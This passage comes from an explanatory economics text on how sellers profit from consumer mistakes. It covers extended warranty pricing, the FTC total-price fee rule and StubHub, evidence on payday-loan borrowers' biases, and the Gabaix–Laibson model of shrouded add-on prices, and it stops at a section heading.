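An extended warranty pays for repairs to a product for some years after purchase. Suppose a television costs $400 and has a 7 per cent chance of needing a repair in that time. A repair should never cost more than a new television, so the warranty pays out at most 0.07 × $400 = $28 on average. An insurer with no other costs would at least break even by charging $28.

*The Effect of Product Misperception on Economic Outcomes* (Abito and Salant, 2018) uses the records of a large American electronics retailer from 1998 to 2004. About one television buyer in four took an extended warranty, paying $90 or more on average. They could expect to get back at most 31 cents of each dollar they spent on it.

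The retailer paid sales commissions out of the rest and shared revenue with the warranty provider. Abito and Salant estimate that its profit after these costs was about 46 per cent of the warranty's price. They also cite a 2003 inquiry by the UK Competition Commission, which estimated that the five largest British electronics retailers earned between £116 million and £152 million a year from extended warranties. The Commission found that fewer than half of warranty buyers had planned to get one before they entered the shop, and that many did not know they could buy one elsewhere.

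Retailers typically offer the extended warranty after the customer has chosen a television, when going elsewhere would be a nuisance. This lets them charge a high price, but doesn't explain why so many people pay it.

### Risk aversion or a wrong belief?

A buyer who knows the true failure rate might still pay more than $28 because they are risk-averse, meaning they will pay extra to avoid an uncertain loss. A buyer who isn't risk-averse might pay the same price because they overestimate how often televisions break. Either explanation fits a single purchase, but the two imply different buyer behavior as televisions get more expensive.

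Let p be the cost of replacing the television, ω the failure probability the buyer has in mind, and r their degree of risk aversion. In Abito and Salant's model, the most that the buyer will pay for a warranty is the price t that solves

ωp − t + (r/2)(ωp² − t²) = 0

If r is zero, this reduces to t = ωp, so the buyer pays what they think the warranty will return on average. If r is above zero, the squared terms make large losses count for more than their size in dollars.

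A buyer who will pay up to $60 for a warranty on a $400 television with a true failure rate of 5 per cent may think the rate is 15 per cent and have no risk aversion, or may know the true rate and have a risk-aversion coefficient (r) of 0.018. For a $600 television with the same failure rate, the mistaken buyer would pay up to $90, while the risk-averse one would pay up to $101.

Abito and Salant compared televisions with the same failure rate but different prices. Willingness to pay for a warranty rose with the television's price more slowly than risk aversion would predict, which fits a mistaken belief about the failure rate. Their estimate of risk aversion was practically zero. Buyers behaved as if a 5 per cent failure rate were about 12 or 13 per cent, depending on the method.

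The size of this error depends on what buyers expect a repair to cost. The main estimate assumes they expect to lose the television's full price. If they expected to lose half of it, they must have treated a 5 per cent failure rate as 25 per cent to pay what they did for the warranty. The estimate of risk aversion rises noticeably above zero only if they expected a repair to cost about 30 per cent of the price, and even then they would have to greatly overestimate the failure rate.

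These results could also arise without any false belief. People may know that a breakdown is unlikely and still give it more weight than its probability warrants, which could count as a preference. To test this, Abito and Salant asked about a thousand people on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, to imagine that they had just bought a $600 television. Those who received no information put the chance of a repair within three years at about 14 per cent on average, when the actual rate was about 5 per cent. Their median willingness to pay for a warranty was $50. Among people who first heard from an imaginary "expert friend" that the chance was 5 per cent, the median was $25, less than the $30 that the warranty could pay out on average.

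In a second experiment, Abito and Salant told 916 other people the true rate of 5 per cent and asked about either a $600 or a $1,000 television. Their answers implied that they treated the rate as about 6.3 per cent, so most of the exaggeration had gone. Nobody in either experiment bought a warranty, and people may be more careless with imaginary money. But the average guess of 14 per cent is close to the belief Abito and Salant had inferred from real purchases.

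### Convenience and peace of mind

A warranty also saves its owner the trouble of finding and paying a repairer. If most people valued this highly, they would pay well above the expected cost of repairs even when they knew the failure rate. The median informed person would pay $25, which suggests that the typical person doesn't value it much. The informed average was higher, about $43, so some people may well value the convenience or security enough to make a warranty a reasonable purchase.

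In *How do people value extended warranties?*, Huysentruyt and Read (2010) report two field surveys in which people greatly overestimated both the chance and the cost of a breakdown, but the "peace of mind" they expected from a warranty was the best predictor of purchases. Peace of mind is a real benefit, but some of the worry that a warranty relieves may come from overestimating the risk. If a shop could remove that worry for free by telling customers the failure rate, but sells them a $90 warranty instead, it is still earning money from a mistake.

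The place of sale affects warranty purchases more than one would expect if buyers simply had a stable preference for insurance. In Abito and Salant's data, people bought a warranty with about 29 per cent of purchases in the shop and 4 per cent of those online. Adjusting for the household, the product and the date raised the online figure to only 12 per cent. Sales staff may alarm customers by mentioning breakdowns, or may just be hard to refuse.

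Price discrimination could explain why a shop sells the warranty separately, since the customers who most want insurance then pay the most. But warranty buyers tended to be poorer, with the lowest income group taking a warranty on 34 per cent of televisions and the highest on 23 per cent. Poorer households have a sensible reason to insure, because replacing a television is harder for them. Abito and Salant assume in their main model that everyone is equally risk-averse, so they could miss a minority for whom the warranty is good value.

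The results for televisions also may not hold for products that break more often. Abito and Salant note that washing machines have a failure rate of 20 to 30 per cent over four years, which leaves less room for buyers to overestimate the risk.

### What happens when buyers know the failure rate

Abito and Salant simulated a market in which everyone knows the true failure rate of televisions. Without mistaken beliefs about that rate, the share of television buyers who take a warranty falls from at least 30 per cent to around 5 per cent, and the retailer loses more than 90 per cent of its warranty profit. The price of a warranty falls by only about 4 per cent, because the few remaining buyers still find it inconvenient to go elsewhere.

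In the simulation, more competition without better information leaves consumers worse off overall. If the retailer has to sell warranties at cost, more than twice as many people buy them. But a warranty on a $400 television with a 7 per cent failure rate is a bad purchase even at cost, because it costs the retailer about $48, including commissions, and pays out at most $28 on average. The lower price helps people who would have bought anyway, but they gain less than the new buyers lose.

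These simulations assume that television prices stay the same. If retailers had been using warranty profits to lower television prices, better-informed customers would face higher television prices. Abito and Salant checked this by comparing 40 television prices in 2003 at Best Buy, which sold extended warranties, and Target, which did not. They found almost no difference.

The UK Competition Commission proposed that shops display the warranty's price next to the product's price. Abito and Salant's results suggest that displaying the product's failure rate would help buyers more.

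### The American rule on total prices

American law now forbids ticket sellers from revealing mandatory fees late in a purchase, as StubHub did in its test. Since May 12, 2025, the FTC's Rule on Unfair or Deceptive Fees has required businesses that advertise live-event tickets or short-term lodging to show the total price, including mandatory fees, more prominently than any other price. They can still charge whatever fees they like and leave taxes, shipping and optional extras out of the total. The rule does not cover airline tickets or car rental, as Travel Market Report's *FTC Moves Against Some Junk Fees* explains. A similar rule for electronics shops would not affect extended warranties, because they are optional.

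StubHub missed the deadline. According to the FTC's *StubHub Complaint*, the company had planned to comply in stages over two days after the rule took effect, leaving National Football League tickets until last. The league was about to publish its schedule, which StubHub described in its plan as "a 99th percentile traffic event for us". StubHub later agreed to pay $10 million to settle the case, with the money going to customers who bought tickets during those days.

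When the FTC adopted the rule, it predicted that consumers would spend up to 53 million fewer hours a year searching for total prices. The StubHub experiment suggests that people would also buy fewer and cheaper tickets, and there is some sign that they have. In a November 2025 call with investors, transcribed in Fintool's *StubHub* (2025), StubHub's chief financial officer, Connie James, estimated the rule's one-time effect on the North American ticket resale market at about 10 per cent.

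The 2015 experiment implies a larger effect for a single site. If revealing fees late raises spending by 21 per cent, returning to full prices should reduce it by about 17 per cent. The effect on the whole market may be smaller because buyers who dislike the full price can no longer switch to a rival that hides its fees. But James's figure is an internal company estimate, and other things changed at the same time. StubHub's sales grew by 6 per cent in 2025, which StubHub's *FY2025 Shareholder Letter* (2026) attributes partly to a larger market share.

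In January 2019, under pressure from the European Commission, Airbnb began including cleaning fees in the prices it displayed to users in the European Union. In *Cleanin’ It Up*, Tran, Madio and colleagues (2026) found that London hosts who had relied more on European guests lowered their cleaning fees relative to other hosts, but only by 1 to 1.5 per cent.

The change had a larger effect on hosts whose listings now looked cheap beside their neighbours', often because they charged no cleaning fee. These hosts raised their prices by 6 to 7 per cent relative to other hosts. Tran and colleagues think these hosts, many of whom were amateurs, had also been overlooking their competitors' fees and so had set their own prices too low. A careful guest who used to add up the fees and choose one of these listings would now pay more.

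## Are payday loans a case of exploited bias?

Payday lenders in the United States post their fees on the shop wall, so the fees don't surprise borrowers the way StubHub's surprised buyers at checkout. If these borrowers make a mistake, it is probably closer to the gym member's. They can see the fee for a two-week loan but may misjudge how many times they will pay it.

### How the loan works

A payday loan is a small cash loan due on the borrower's next payday, usually about two weeks away. The borrower shows proof of income and leaves a post-dated cheque for the loan plus the fee. Allcott, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Are High-Interest Loans Predatory?*, put the typical fee at $15 per $100 borrowed.

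Somebody who borrows $300 therefore owes $345 on payday. If they can't spare that much, they can pay the $45 fee and keep the $300 until the next payday. Indiana forbids this kind of renewal, but a borrower there can repay the loan and immediately take out another, which has much the same effect. After three months and six fees, the borrower has paid $270 and still owes $300. Bertrand and Morse (2009), in *Information Disclosure, Cognitive Biases and Payday Borrowing*, calculate that the same debt on a credit card would cost about $15 in interest.

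A fee of 15 per cent every two weeks comes to 391 per cent over a year. Some reports give much higher rates. American Banker's *Evidence Backing Payday Lenders' Risk Argument* quotes 7,295 per cent, which assumes a fee of $18 per $100 every two weeks, with the borrower adding each fee to the loan and paying nothing for a year. Real debts seldom grow like that. Most people who reborrow take out the same amount as before, so their fees add up but do not compound.

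### The accusation

Consumer advocates say payday lenders depend on people who can't get out of debt. Leslie Parrish of the Center for Responsible Lending told American Banker that the industry "really relies on trapped borrowers for the bulk of its revenues".

Repeat borrowing is common. In 2011 and 2012, borrowers followed more than 80 per cent of payday loans with another within 30 days. Yet the Congressional Research Service, in *CFPB Finalizes New Payday Lending Rule, Reversing Prior Regulation*, reports that 36 per cent of borrowers starting a new series of loans repaid without renewing, while 15 per cent of series ran to ten loans or more. Those long series accounted for half of all outstanding loans. The 80 per cent figure is a share of loans rather than borrowers, so a person who takes ten loans in a row adds nine renewals to the count.

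A long series of loans is not in itself evidence of a mistake. A worker whose car breaks down may know it will take three months to save $300 and still prefer paying $270 in fees to losing the job. The lender exploits a bias only if the borrower misjudged the cost, for example by wrongly expecting to repay sooner, and would otherwise have borrowed less or not at all.

### How slight naivety can cause a large loss

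Heidhues and Kőszegi (2010), in *Exploiting Naïvete about Self-Control in the Credit Market*, show how competing lenders could design a loan around such a mistake. In their model, the borrower receives an amount c now and repays q in period 1 and r in period 2. Repaying x dollars in one period causes hardship k(x), which rises faster than x because each further dollar is harder to find. When signing, the borrower values the loan at

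c − k(q) − k(r)

In period 1, the borrower chooses the repayment option with the lower value of k(q) + βk(r). As in the gym model, a naive borrower expects to use a larger number, β̂, in place of β.

For example, suppose each borrowed dollar is worth one point to the borrower, and repaying x dollars in one instalment takes away x²/200 points. Repaying $100 then takes away 50 points, and repaying $200 takes away 200. The lender has no costs, so it breaks even if it gets its money back. The best loan is $200, repaid in two instalments of $100, which leaves the borrower 100 points better off. A sophisticated borrower gets this contract, with no option to delay.

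Now suppose a borrower has a β of 0.5 but believes it is 0.51. A rival lender offers $300 and asks for only $173 back, due in period 1. The small print allows the borrower to pay $100 in period 1 and $200 in period 2 instead. Paying on schedule would cost 150 points. The borrower expects that in period 1 delaying will seem to cost 50 + 0.51 × 200 = 152 points, so they plan to pay on schedule and gain 150 points from the loan.

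In period 1, delaying seems like a loss of 50 + 0.5 × 200 = 150 points, the same as repaying on schedule, so the lender can tip the choice toward delay with a discount of a few cents. The borrower puts off $73 at a cost of $200, repays $300 in all, and ends up with 300 − 50 − 200 = 50 points, half of what the simpler loan would have given them. The lender can afford to offer the cheap schedule because nobody follows it.

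In general, the sophisticated borrower's repayments satisfy k′(q) = k′(r) = 1, while the naive borrower's satisfy k′(q) = 1 and k′(r) = 1/β. The belief β̂ appears in neither condition, so a naive borrower whose belief is off by 0.01 makes the same repayments as one whose belief is off by 0.5. The loss depends on the present bias, β. If β were 0.8 in this example, the naive borrower would end up with about 97 points instead of 100.

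Competition doesn't help, for the same reason as with gyms. A lender offering the simpler loan would promise 100 points to a customer who expects 150 elsewhere. Heidhues and Kőszegi propose banning large penalties for small delays. If borrowers could delay a small part of their repayment for a proportionate charge, those who misjudged themselves slightly would make only a small mistake in borrowing.

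Payday loans fit this model less well than the credit cards and subprime mortgages that Heidhues and Kőszegi had in mind. As in the model, a payday lender demands the whole sum in one payment and charges for more time. But the first two weeks cost as much as any later two, so the lender has no cheap repayment schedule to attract borrowers, and anyone who reborrows only part of the loan pays a correspondingly smaller fee.

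Allcott and colleagues also object that the borrower in the model knows in advance exactly how hard each repayment will be. Real borrowers face car repairs and cancelled shifts. When such surprises are large, people repay in a good fortnight and reborrow in a bad one whatever they believe about their willpower, so slightly misjudging it changes what they do only when the decision is close. But they take the terms of the loan as fixed, whereas the large losses in the 2010 model come from lenders choosing terms to suit the mistake. Their objection is therefore more convincing for payday loans, where state law sets many of the terms, than for credit in general.

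### Adding up the fees

Bertrand and Morse tested whether borrowers understood how much their loans cost. In 2008 they worked with 77 shops of a national payday chain, which handed customers their cash in an envelope. On randomly chosen days, the envelope carried extra information. One version listed the total fees on a $300 loan kept for two weeks, one month, two months and three months, beside the cost of the same debt on a credit card. Another compared annual interest rates, and a third showed how many times people typically renew before they repay. The researchers followed 1,441 customers for about four months.

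In the control group, people borrowed in 54 per cent of the pay periods that followed. The envelope with the dollar totals reduced that share by 5.9 percentage points, or about a ninth. The other two envelopes had smaller and less certain effects on whether people borrowed. A savings planner that some customers also received made no difference.

Fully informed borrowers could have done the sum themselves and had no reason to react to it, so the result suggests that some people had not done it. In a telephone survey of 185 participants, about 40 per cent said they didn't know what a $300 loan would cost over three months, and most of those who gave a figure gave the fee for a single pay period. Some customers may just have disliked the comparison with credit cards, which many of them could not get. Others may have switched lenders, although the effect was about as large in areas with few or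 no competing shops. Roughly nine in ten of the loans that people would otherwise have taken still went ahead.

### Predicting the next loan

Two surveys compared borrowers' expectations with their later borrowing. In one, reported in *Assessing the Optimism of Payday Loan Borrowers* (2013), the legal scholar Ronald Mann asked people taking out a loan how long it would be before they went a whole pay period without one. About 60 per cent were right to within three days. But people who ended up in long series of loans generally underestimated how long they would be in debt. They also pay the most fees, so much of lenders' revenue could still come from borrowers who misjudged. In *Reframing the Debate about Payday Lending* (2015), DeYoung, Mann and colleagues described the evidence on whether borrowers in long series are too optimistic as limited and mixed.

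Allcott and colleagues ran a larger test in 41 Indiana shops in early 2019. They asked 1,205 borrowers how likely they were to take out another payday loan within eight weeks, then checked a state database that covers every lender. The average prediction was 70 per cent, and 74 per cent of the control group borrowed again. Before publishing, the researchers asked 103 experts to guess the result. On average, the experts expected borrowers to be wrong by 30 percentage points.

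People who had taken three loans or fewer from the lender in the previous six months, about a quarter of the sample, underestimated their chance of reborrowing by 20 percentage points, while the rest were right on average. This looks like learning from experience, and the difference remained when the researchers accounted for income, credit score and loan size. But they did not follow the same people over time, so some of the difference could arise because overoptimistic borrowers give up payday loans early.

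Most experienced borrowers therefore seem to know they will borrow again. Yet the customers Bertrand and Morse studied were also experienced, with an average of nine loans in the previous year, and some of them responded to the dollar totals. A borrower can correctly expect another loan without having added up what a year of them costs. The Indiana borrowers were also asked only whether they would borrow again within eight weeks, so someone who expected one more loan and took three counts as having predicted correctly.

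### People who know they will give in

To find out whether borrowers knew about their own present bias, Allcott and colleagues offered a reward of $100 to anyone who took no payday loan for eight weeks, and asked how much guaranteed money people would accept instead. Borrowers expected the reward to cut their chance of reborrowing from 70 to 50 per cent. For somebody who trusts their future decisions, and who doesn't mind risk, such an offer is worth about

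$100 − $100 × (0.70 + 0.50)/2 = $40

The average borrower valued an incentive not to borrow at $52, even though the same people disliked risk enough to value a coin flip for $100 at only $42. They were apparently willing to pay for help avoiding loans. More than half also said they would "very much" like extra motivation to stay out of payday debt.

From these answers, Allcott and colleagues estimate an average β between 0.74 and 0.83, and find that borrowers' beliefs about it are nearly correct. The reward cut reborrowing by about 4 percentage points instead of the 20 that borrowers expected. Many may have forgotten about it. Still, the error suggests that borrowers had learned how they behave in familiar conditions but not how they would respond to new ones.

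A natural experiment in Texas also points to present bias. Loans there had to last at least seven days, so a customer who came in seven days before payday had one week to repay, while one who came in a day later had until the following payday for the same fee. According to Allcott and colleagues' summary of *Time to Repay or Time to Delay*, borrowers with more time were no more likely to repay. If they had only needed a little longer to find the money, the extra time should have helped.

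Default is harder to interpret because delaying it can be either naive or sensible. Skiba and Tobacman (2008), in *Payday Loans, Uncertainty, and Discounting*, studied one lender's records and found that many people defaulted only after paying a lot in fees. Anyone who expected to default could have saved money by doing so earlier, which suggests that these borrowers were naive. But a borrower hoping for a large payment, such as a tax refund or a month of overtime, might sensibly keep the loan going and default only when the money fails to arrive.

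### Where the fees go

Payday lenders do not seem to make unusual profits. Summarising a study with Tobacman in *Are Payday Loans as Profitable as We Think?* (Credit Slips, 2008), Skiba reported that lenders' returns differ little from those of other financial firms. American Banker puts their return on equity at 10 per cent. Allcott and colleagues cite a 2009 Ernst & Young estimate that pre-tax profit was less than 9 per cent of revenue. Running the shops accounted for 62 per cent of costs and unpaid loans for 25 per cent.

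Fixed costs explain much of the price. Checking a pay slip takes a clerk about as long for a $100 loan as for a $1,000 one, and a $15 fee does not cover much of a clerk's time. Payday shops are also cheap to open, so high fees may attract new shops until each has just enough customers to cover its rent. *Payday Lending*, an earlier study of shop records from two lenders, found that renewals were no more profitable in themselves than other loans, but that they added to the volume over which a shop spreads its costs.

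A lender with low profits may still be exploiting its customers, as with the bank that made no profit from its overlooked fees. Borrowers can also lose much more than lenders gain, for example by going bankrupt, which earns the lender nothing. Skiba and Tobacman (2019), in *Do Payday Loans Cause Bankruptcy?*, compared applicants just above and just below a lender's cut-off for approval, and estimated that getting a payday loan doubled the rate of personal bankruptcy. Other studies have found both good and bad effects of access to payday loans, and a bankruptcy rate alone cannot show whether the decision to borrow was a mistake.

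### Bans, caps and limits on renewal

Allcott and colleagues used their estimates to simulate different rules. With loans capped at $500, borrowers with the estimated biases got 89 to 96 per cent of the benefit that people without present bias would get. A ban would remove that benefit, and a tighter cap of $400 would also leave borrowers worse off. Requiring borrowers to clear the debt by the third loan helped in some versions of the model, because it pushed them to repay when their long-run selves would have wanted to.

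These results depend on borrowers foreseeing most of the cost. Suppose μ is the chance of reborrowing. In the model, present bias multiplies the cost of repaying by at most

1 / (1 − (1 − β)μ)

for a borrower who foresees it. For an inexperienced borrower with β = 0.70, β̂ = 0.78 and μ = 0.75, this gives a real cost 29 per cent above that of someone without present bias, and an expected cost 20 per cent above. The borrower underestimates the total by only about 7 per cent, provided that they soon learn. The model leaves out people who overlook cheaper credit, and it doesn't allow for a renewal limit merely splitting one long debt into several short ones.

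American law has mostly relied on bans and caps. By 2019, 18 states had effectively banned payday loans, and Illinois and New Mexico have since capped interest at 36 per cent a year. On a two-week loan of $300, the cap allows a charge of about $4, which Bertrand and Morse say is too little to cover defaults.

In 2017 the federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) adopted a rule requiring lenders to check whether borrowers could afford to repay. The agency expected the rule to cut payday lenders' revenue by 71 to 76 per cent. To justify it, the agency had to show that borrowers could not reasonably avoid the harm, and it relied heavily on Mann's survey as evidence that many couldn't predict how long they would be in debt. The CFPB (2020) revoked the requirement, saying that data from one lender in five states were not robust enough for a rule with such large effects. Mann had told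 the agency that the survey showed most borrowers understood their loans reasonably well.

The CFPB kept a separate part of the rule that restricts further withdrawals from a borrower's bank account after two failed attempts in a row (Venable 2020). Lenders had to comply from March 30, 2025, but two days earlier the agency announced that it would not prioritize enforcement.

### Advances on wages

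Many workers now use a newer product, the wage advance. An employer's payroll partner or a phone app pays workers part of the wages they have already earned, then takes the money back on payday. The charge is usually a few dollars for instant payment, and some apps also prompt users to tip. A $3 charge on $100 taken ten days before payday is an annual rate of about 110 per cent, well below that of a payday loan but far above that of a credit card.

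In December 2025 the CFPB said that some of these advances are not credit under federal lending law, so their providers do not have to quote an annual rate. The exemption covers advances that the provider recovers through payroll and cannot legally collect any other way.

A wage advance leaves the next pay packet short, so a user may need another advance, just as a payday borrower may need another loan. The sums are smaller, which limits the damage from each mistake. But Allcott and colleagues suggest that payday borrowers learn because the stakes are high and the feedback is clear. With a $3 charge, the stakes are lower and the feedback is less clear, so people who use wage advances may learn less from experience than payday borrowers seem to.

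### How much is bias and how much is need?

In Indiana, actual reborrowing was 74 per cent, only 4 percentage points more than borrowers predicted on average. This average gap probably understates individual mistakes, because some borrowers' pessimism offset others' optimism. When asked about past borrowing, 36 per cent said they had borrowed more often than they expected and 25 per cent less often. Even so, these answers are hard to reconcile with the claim that the industry gets most of its revenue from people who misjudge when they will repay. Exploitation is clearest in a new borrower's first few loans, a stage every long-term borrower has gone through.

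Present bias probably accounts for more of the fees than naivety does. Experienced borrowers know they will renew more often than they would like, but they borrow anyway because they need the money. A lender earns more from them than it would if they had better self-control, but under the definition used here it exploits them only if they are also mistaken about something, such as the total cost.

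Most of the remaining demand looks like real need, because people are short of money and have few cheaper ways to get it. But some of that need comes from bias. Allcott and colleagues cite research by Leary and Wang, which found that people sometimes turn to payday loans because they failed to plan for a predictable drop in income.

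## Why do rivals not win customers by exposing hidden prices?

Payday lenders post their fees on the wall, but hotels, banks and printer makers often leave customers to discover some charges for themselves. It seems a rival could win those customers by telling them about the hidden fee and offering a lower total price. Economists have had two reasons to expect this. Buyers should suspect that a missing price is high, and an honest rival should profit from the customers it attracts.

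### Why hiding a price should fail

Suppose that hotels in a town charge between $0 and $20 for parking, that each can announce its charge for free, and that guests are rational. The hotel with free parking will announce it. Guests then know that every hotel that hasn't announced a price charges something, so the cheapest of these will announce its price to avoid being grouped with more expensive hotels. The next cheapest then has the same reason to announce, and this continues until only the $20 hotel is left and guests can infer its charge. Economists call this unravelling. Gabaix and Laibson (2006), in *Shrouded Attributes, Consumer Myopia, and Information Suppression in Competitive Markets*, trace the reasoning to work by Paul Milgrom and Boyan Jovanovic in the early 1980s.

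Unravelling works only if buyers treat silence as bad news. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News*, tested this with a laboratory game in which a sender had private information and chose whether to disclose it to a receiver. Senders disclosed good news and withheld bad news, and many receivers were not suspicious enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback. This partly supports the assumption that naive consumers do not ask why an offer looks so good. Senders who withheld information also predicted fairly accurately how receivers would react.

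The economist Carl Shapiro made a different argument in 1995, about equipment whose owners later have to buy expensive parts and service. High prices for these extras cause waste, because owners go without things that would cost little to supply. Shapiro reasoned that a manufacturer could raise the price of its equipment towards cost, lower the price of the extras towards cost, and tell buyers that its total price was no higher than anyone else's. The better deal would attract buyers, and the manufacturer could keep part of the value that had been wasted. This would work even if buyers didn't already suspect that extras were expensive, because the manufacturer would tell them.

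Yet firms sometimes go to some trouble to hide prices. Gabaix and Laibson found that on Hewlett-Packard's website, it took more clicks to get from a printer's home page to the cost of printing a page than to any other information about the printer. The company already had a website, so the expense of publishing the figure can't explain why it was so hard to find.

Models with only rational buyers can explain why add-ons are expensive. A hotel guest who has checked in can't easily shop around for parking, and the guests who use the extras may be willing to pay more. But in these models a firm that can announce its prices for free will do so, which makes it hard to explain why Hewlett-Packard's website would hide costs it could disclose for free.

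### How the shrouding model works

Gabaix and Laibson built a model in which Shapiro's honest manufacturer could advertise at no cost and still would not bother. Events happen in this order:

- Each firm sets a price p for the base good and a price p̂ for the add-on, and decides whether to hide or reveal p̂.
- Customers choose a firm. A share α of them are naive and compare only base prices. The rest are sophisticated. If a firm hides its fee, they correctly assume the worst, and they can spend effort worth e on arranging to do without the add-on.
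- Everyone sees the add-on's price, and those who have made no other arrangement buy it.

A firm can't charge more than p̄ for the add-on, because above that price customers would find a last-minute way to avoid it or go elsewhere, or the law would forbid the charge. The effort of avoiding the add-on by planning ahead, e, is less than p̄ because planning ahead is easier than escaping at the last minute. If any firm reveals its fee, a fraction λ of the naive customers notice and become sophisticated, which means they know to check for fees at every firm, including those that hide them.

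Suppose for now that the add-on costs nothing to supply. A firm then has two sensible fees to choose from. If it charges e, nobody gains by avoiding the add-on, so everyone buys it and the firm earns e per customer. If it charges p̄, only naive customers buy, and the firm earns αp̄ per customer on average. The high fee is better for the firm when αp̄ is greater than e, or in other words when

α > e / p̄

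Write c for the cost of supplying the base good and suppose that competition is perfect. When the naive share is above this threshold, there is an equilibrium (a set of choices from which no firm can profitably depart on its own) in which every firm hides its fee and charges

p = c − αp̄ and p̂ = p̄

When the naive share is below the threshold, there is an equilibrium in which firms reveal their fees and charge

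p = c − e and p̂ = e

Firms break even on both sides of the threshold. If competition is weaker, they add the same profit margin to the base price in both cases.

### An honest hotel with no guests

Suppose a hotel room costs $100 to supply and parking costs the hotel nothing. The hotel can charge at most $20 for parking, and a guest who plans ahead can do without it for $10 in taxi fares and inconvenience. The threshold is 10/20, so hotels can keep hiding the parking price if more than half of guests are naive.

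Suppose that 70 per cent of guests are naive. Parking fees then bring in an average of 0.7 × $20 = $14 per guest, and competition pushes the room price down to $86. Naive guests pay $106 in total. Sophisticated guests pay $86 and bear $10 of inconvenience, for a total of $96.

Now an honest hotel opens next door. It charges $100 with free parking and advertises what people really pay at the other hotels. A naive guest who reads the advertisement learns that the usual stay costs $106, but also that the extra charge is for parking. If they leave the car at home, they can have the $86 room for a total of only $96, counting both money and inconvenience. So they keep staying at the old hotel and are $10 better off, while the honest hotel gains nothing from informing them.

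To win this guest, the honest hotel would have to charge less than $96 in total, losing more than $4 on every room. Guests who missed the advertisement would not choose it either, because they compare its $100 room with one at $86. The honest hotel could match the $86 room price and charge $20 for parking while warning people about parking fees, but then fewer of its guests would pay for parking and it would make a loss.

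Shapiro was right that hidden prices create waste. Three in ten guests put up with $10 of inconvenience to avoid using a parking space that costs nothing to provide, an average loss of $3 per guest. But an honest hotel can't profit by eliminating this waste. Educated guests who switched to it would avoid the $10 of inconvenience but lose a $14 discount that naive guests pay for.

The discount shrinks when fewer guests are naive. Suppose that 40 per cent are naive and every hotel hides its parking fee. Parking then brings in an average of only $8 per guest, so hotels charge $92 for the room. Naive guests pay $112 in total, and a sophisticated guest's stay costs $102. An honest hotel can charge $101 with free parking. Each sophisticated guest who hears about the offer saves a dollar by switching, and the hotel earns a dollar on each of them, so hiding the fee is no longer an equilibrium.

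| Share of guests who are naive | Room price if all hotels hide the fee | Total for a naive guest | Total for a sophisticated guest, with inconvenience | Lowest total an honest hotel can afford |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $80 | $100 | $90 | $100 |
| 70% | $86 | $106 | $96 | $100 |
| 50% | $90 | $110 | $100 | $100 |
| 40% | $92 | $112 | $102 | $100 |

The first row is Gabaix and Laibson's example, which has no sophisticated guests at first, so the $90 is what a stay would cost the first guest to learn about the fee. In the lecture slides *Shrouded Attributes*, Sarver (2024) works through the same hotel with 75 per cent of guests naive and with 25 per cent naive, and gets the same pattern.

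Once hotels in the 40 per cent town reveal their fees, competition brings the total down to $100 for everyone, but hotels may still charge for parking. As Sarver explains, if some naive guests overlook even an openly stated fee, a hotel can attract them by taking a dollar off the room and adding it to the parking. Hotels keep doing this until the room costs $90 and parking costs $10, because informed guests would take a taxi if parking cost any more.

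### Two possible outcomes in the same market

A naive share above the threshold makes hiding possible, but not always inevitable. Suppose again that 70 per cent of guests start out naive, and that an announcement by any hotel gets through to half of them. If the other hotels are already open about parking, only 35 per cent of guests are still naive, which is below the threshold, so a hotel has nothing to gain from a $20 parking fee. The town's hotels could therefore end up either hiding parking prices or disclosing them, and the model doesn't determine which.

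If announcements get through to only a fifth of naive guests, 56 per cent of all guests stay naive whatever the hotels say. Openness is then no longer an equilibrium if advertising costs anything at all, and the only symmetric equilibrium is for all hotels to hide their prices. The result therefore depends a good deal on the share of naive guests who understand the announcements, which the model takes as given.

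### The curse of debiasing

Gabaix and Laibson call the honest hotel's problem the curse of debiasing. Educating a naive consumer makes them less profitable to every firm, including the one that educates them. In the 70 per cent town, a naive guest brings in $6 more than their room costs, but once educated, the same guest pays $14 less than that cost. The old hotel is then $20 worse off and the honest hotel has gained nothing, so neither has a reason to explain parking fees.

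The curse depends on guests having a cheap way to avoid the fee. If doing without parking cost $15 instead of $10, a stay at the old hotel would cost an educated guest $101, and the honest hotel could win that guest by charging $100.50.

An honest rival also struggles when customers can't avoid the fee. If every guest had to pay $20 for parking, competition would lower the room price to $80, and a stay would cost $100 everywhere. An honest hotel that advertises the full $100 can match that total but can't beat it, and it looks $20 more expensive to anyone who doesn't know about the fee. Gabaix and Laibson find that firms keep hiding unavoidable fees as long as some customers overlook them. StubHub's booking fee was both hidden and unavoidable.

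The curse also depends on firms being unable to keep sophisticated customers out. A hotel would like to turn away the guest who pays $86 and arrives by taxi, but it can't identify that guest at booking. Raising the room price would drive off naive guests too, since it is the only price they compare. If the hotel could recognise sophisticated guests in advance, it would charge them the full $100, and they would have no reason to prefer it to the honest hotel.

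Gabaix and Laibson describe a Chase credit card that charged no interest on debts transferred from other cards. The small print allowed the bank to put repayments towards the interest-free debt first, so anything the customer bought with the card gathered interest until they had paid off the whole transfer. Somebody who understood this could move their debt to Chase, never buy anything with the card, and get a free loan at the expense of customers who used it for purchases.

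Educating consumers can also destroy profits when no customers are subsidising others. Laibson points out that telling people bottled water is no better than tap water makes them willing to pay less for it. Likewise, a fund company that convinced investors that picking stocks doesn't work would send them to index funds, where competition is strong and profits are low.

### Other reasons to stay quiet

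In the basic model, everyone buys a printer or a hotel room from some firm. But a person who learns what a cheap printer costs to run may decide not to own a printer, so a manufacturer that publicises its rivals' ink prices might lose some potential customers.

In their model, Gabaix and Laibson also assume that a warning about one firm's fees makes people check every firm's fees. They admit that people may instead think only about the firm that raised the subject. A bank that advertises its low overdraft fee could then become the one people associate with overdraft fees. Firms can also keep hiding prices more easily if advertising costs money, especially where competition is already weak.

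Gabaix and Laibson mention a suggestion by Ian Ayres and Barry Nalebuff that some firms are short-sighted, and would earn more in the long run from cheap add-ons and a good reputation. This is hard to rule out for any particular hotel, but it could explain a whole industry only if many competing firms made the same mistake for years. That is possible, since consumers seem to make lasting mistakes too.

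A legal cap on the fee can remove a firm's incentive to hide it. Suppose the town where 70 per cent of guests are naive caps parking at $12. A hotel that hides the fee and charges only naive guests now gets 0.7 × $12 = $8.40 per guest, less than the $10 it can get by charging everyone openly. In the model, hiding is then no longer an equilibrium, even though the cap is above the price that hotels end up charging. Singapore has had such a cap on hotel telephone calls, which limited the mark-up to 30 Singaporean cents. Gabaix and Laibson warn, however, that controls on mark-ups often do more harm than good.

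### A bank that mentioned its overdrafts

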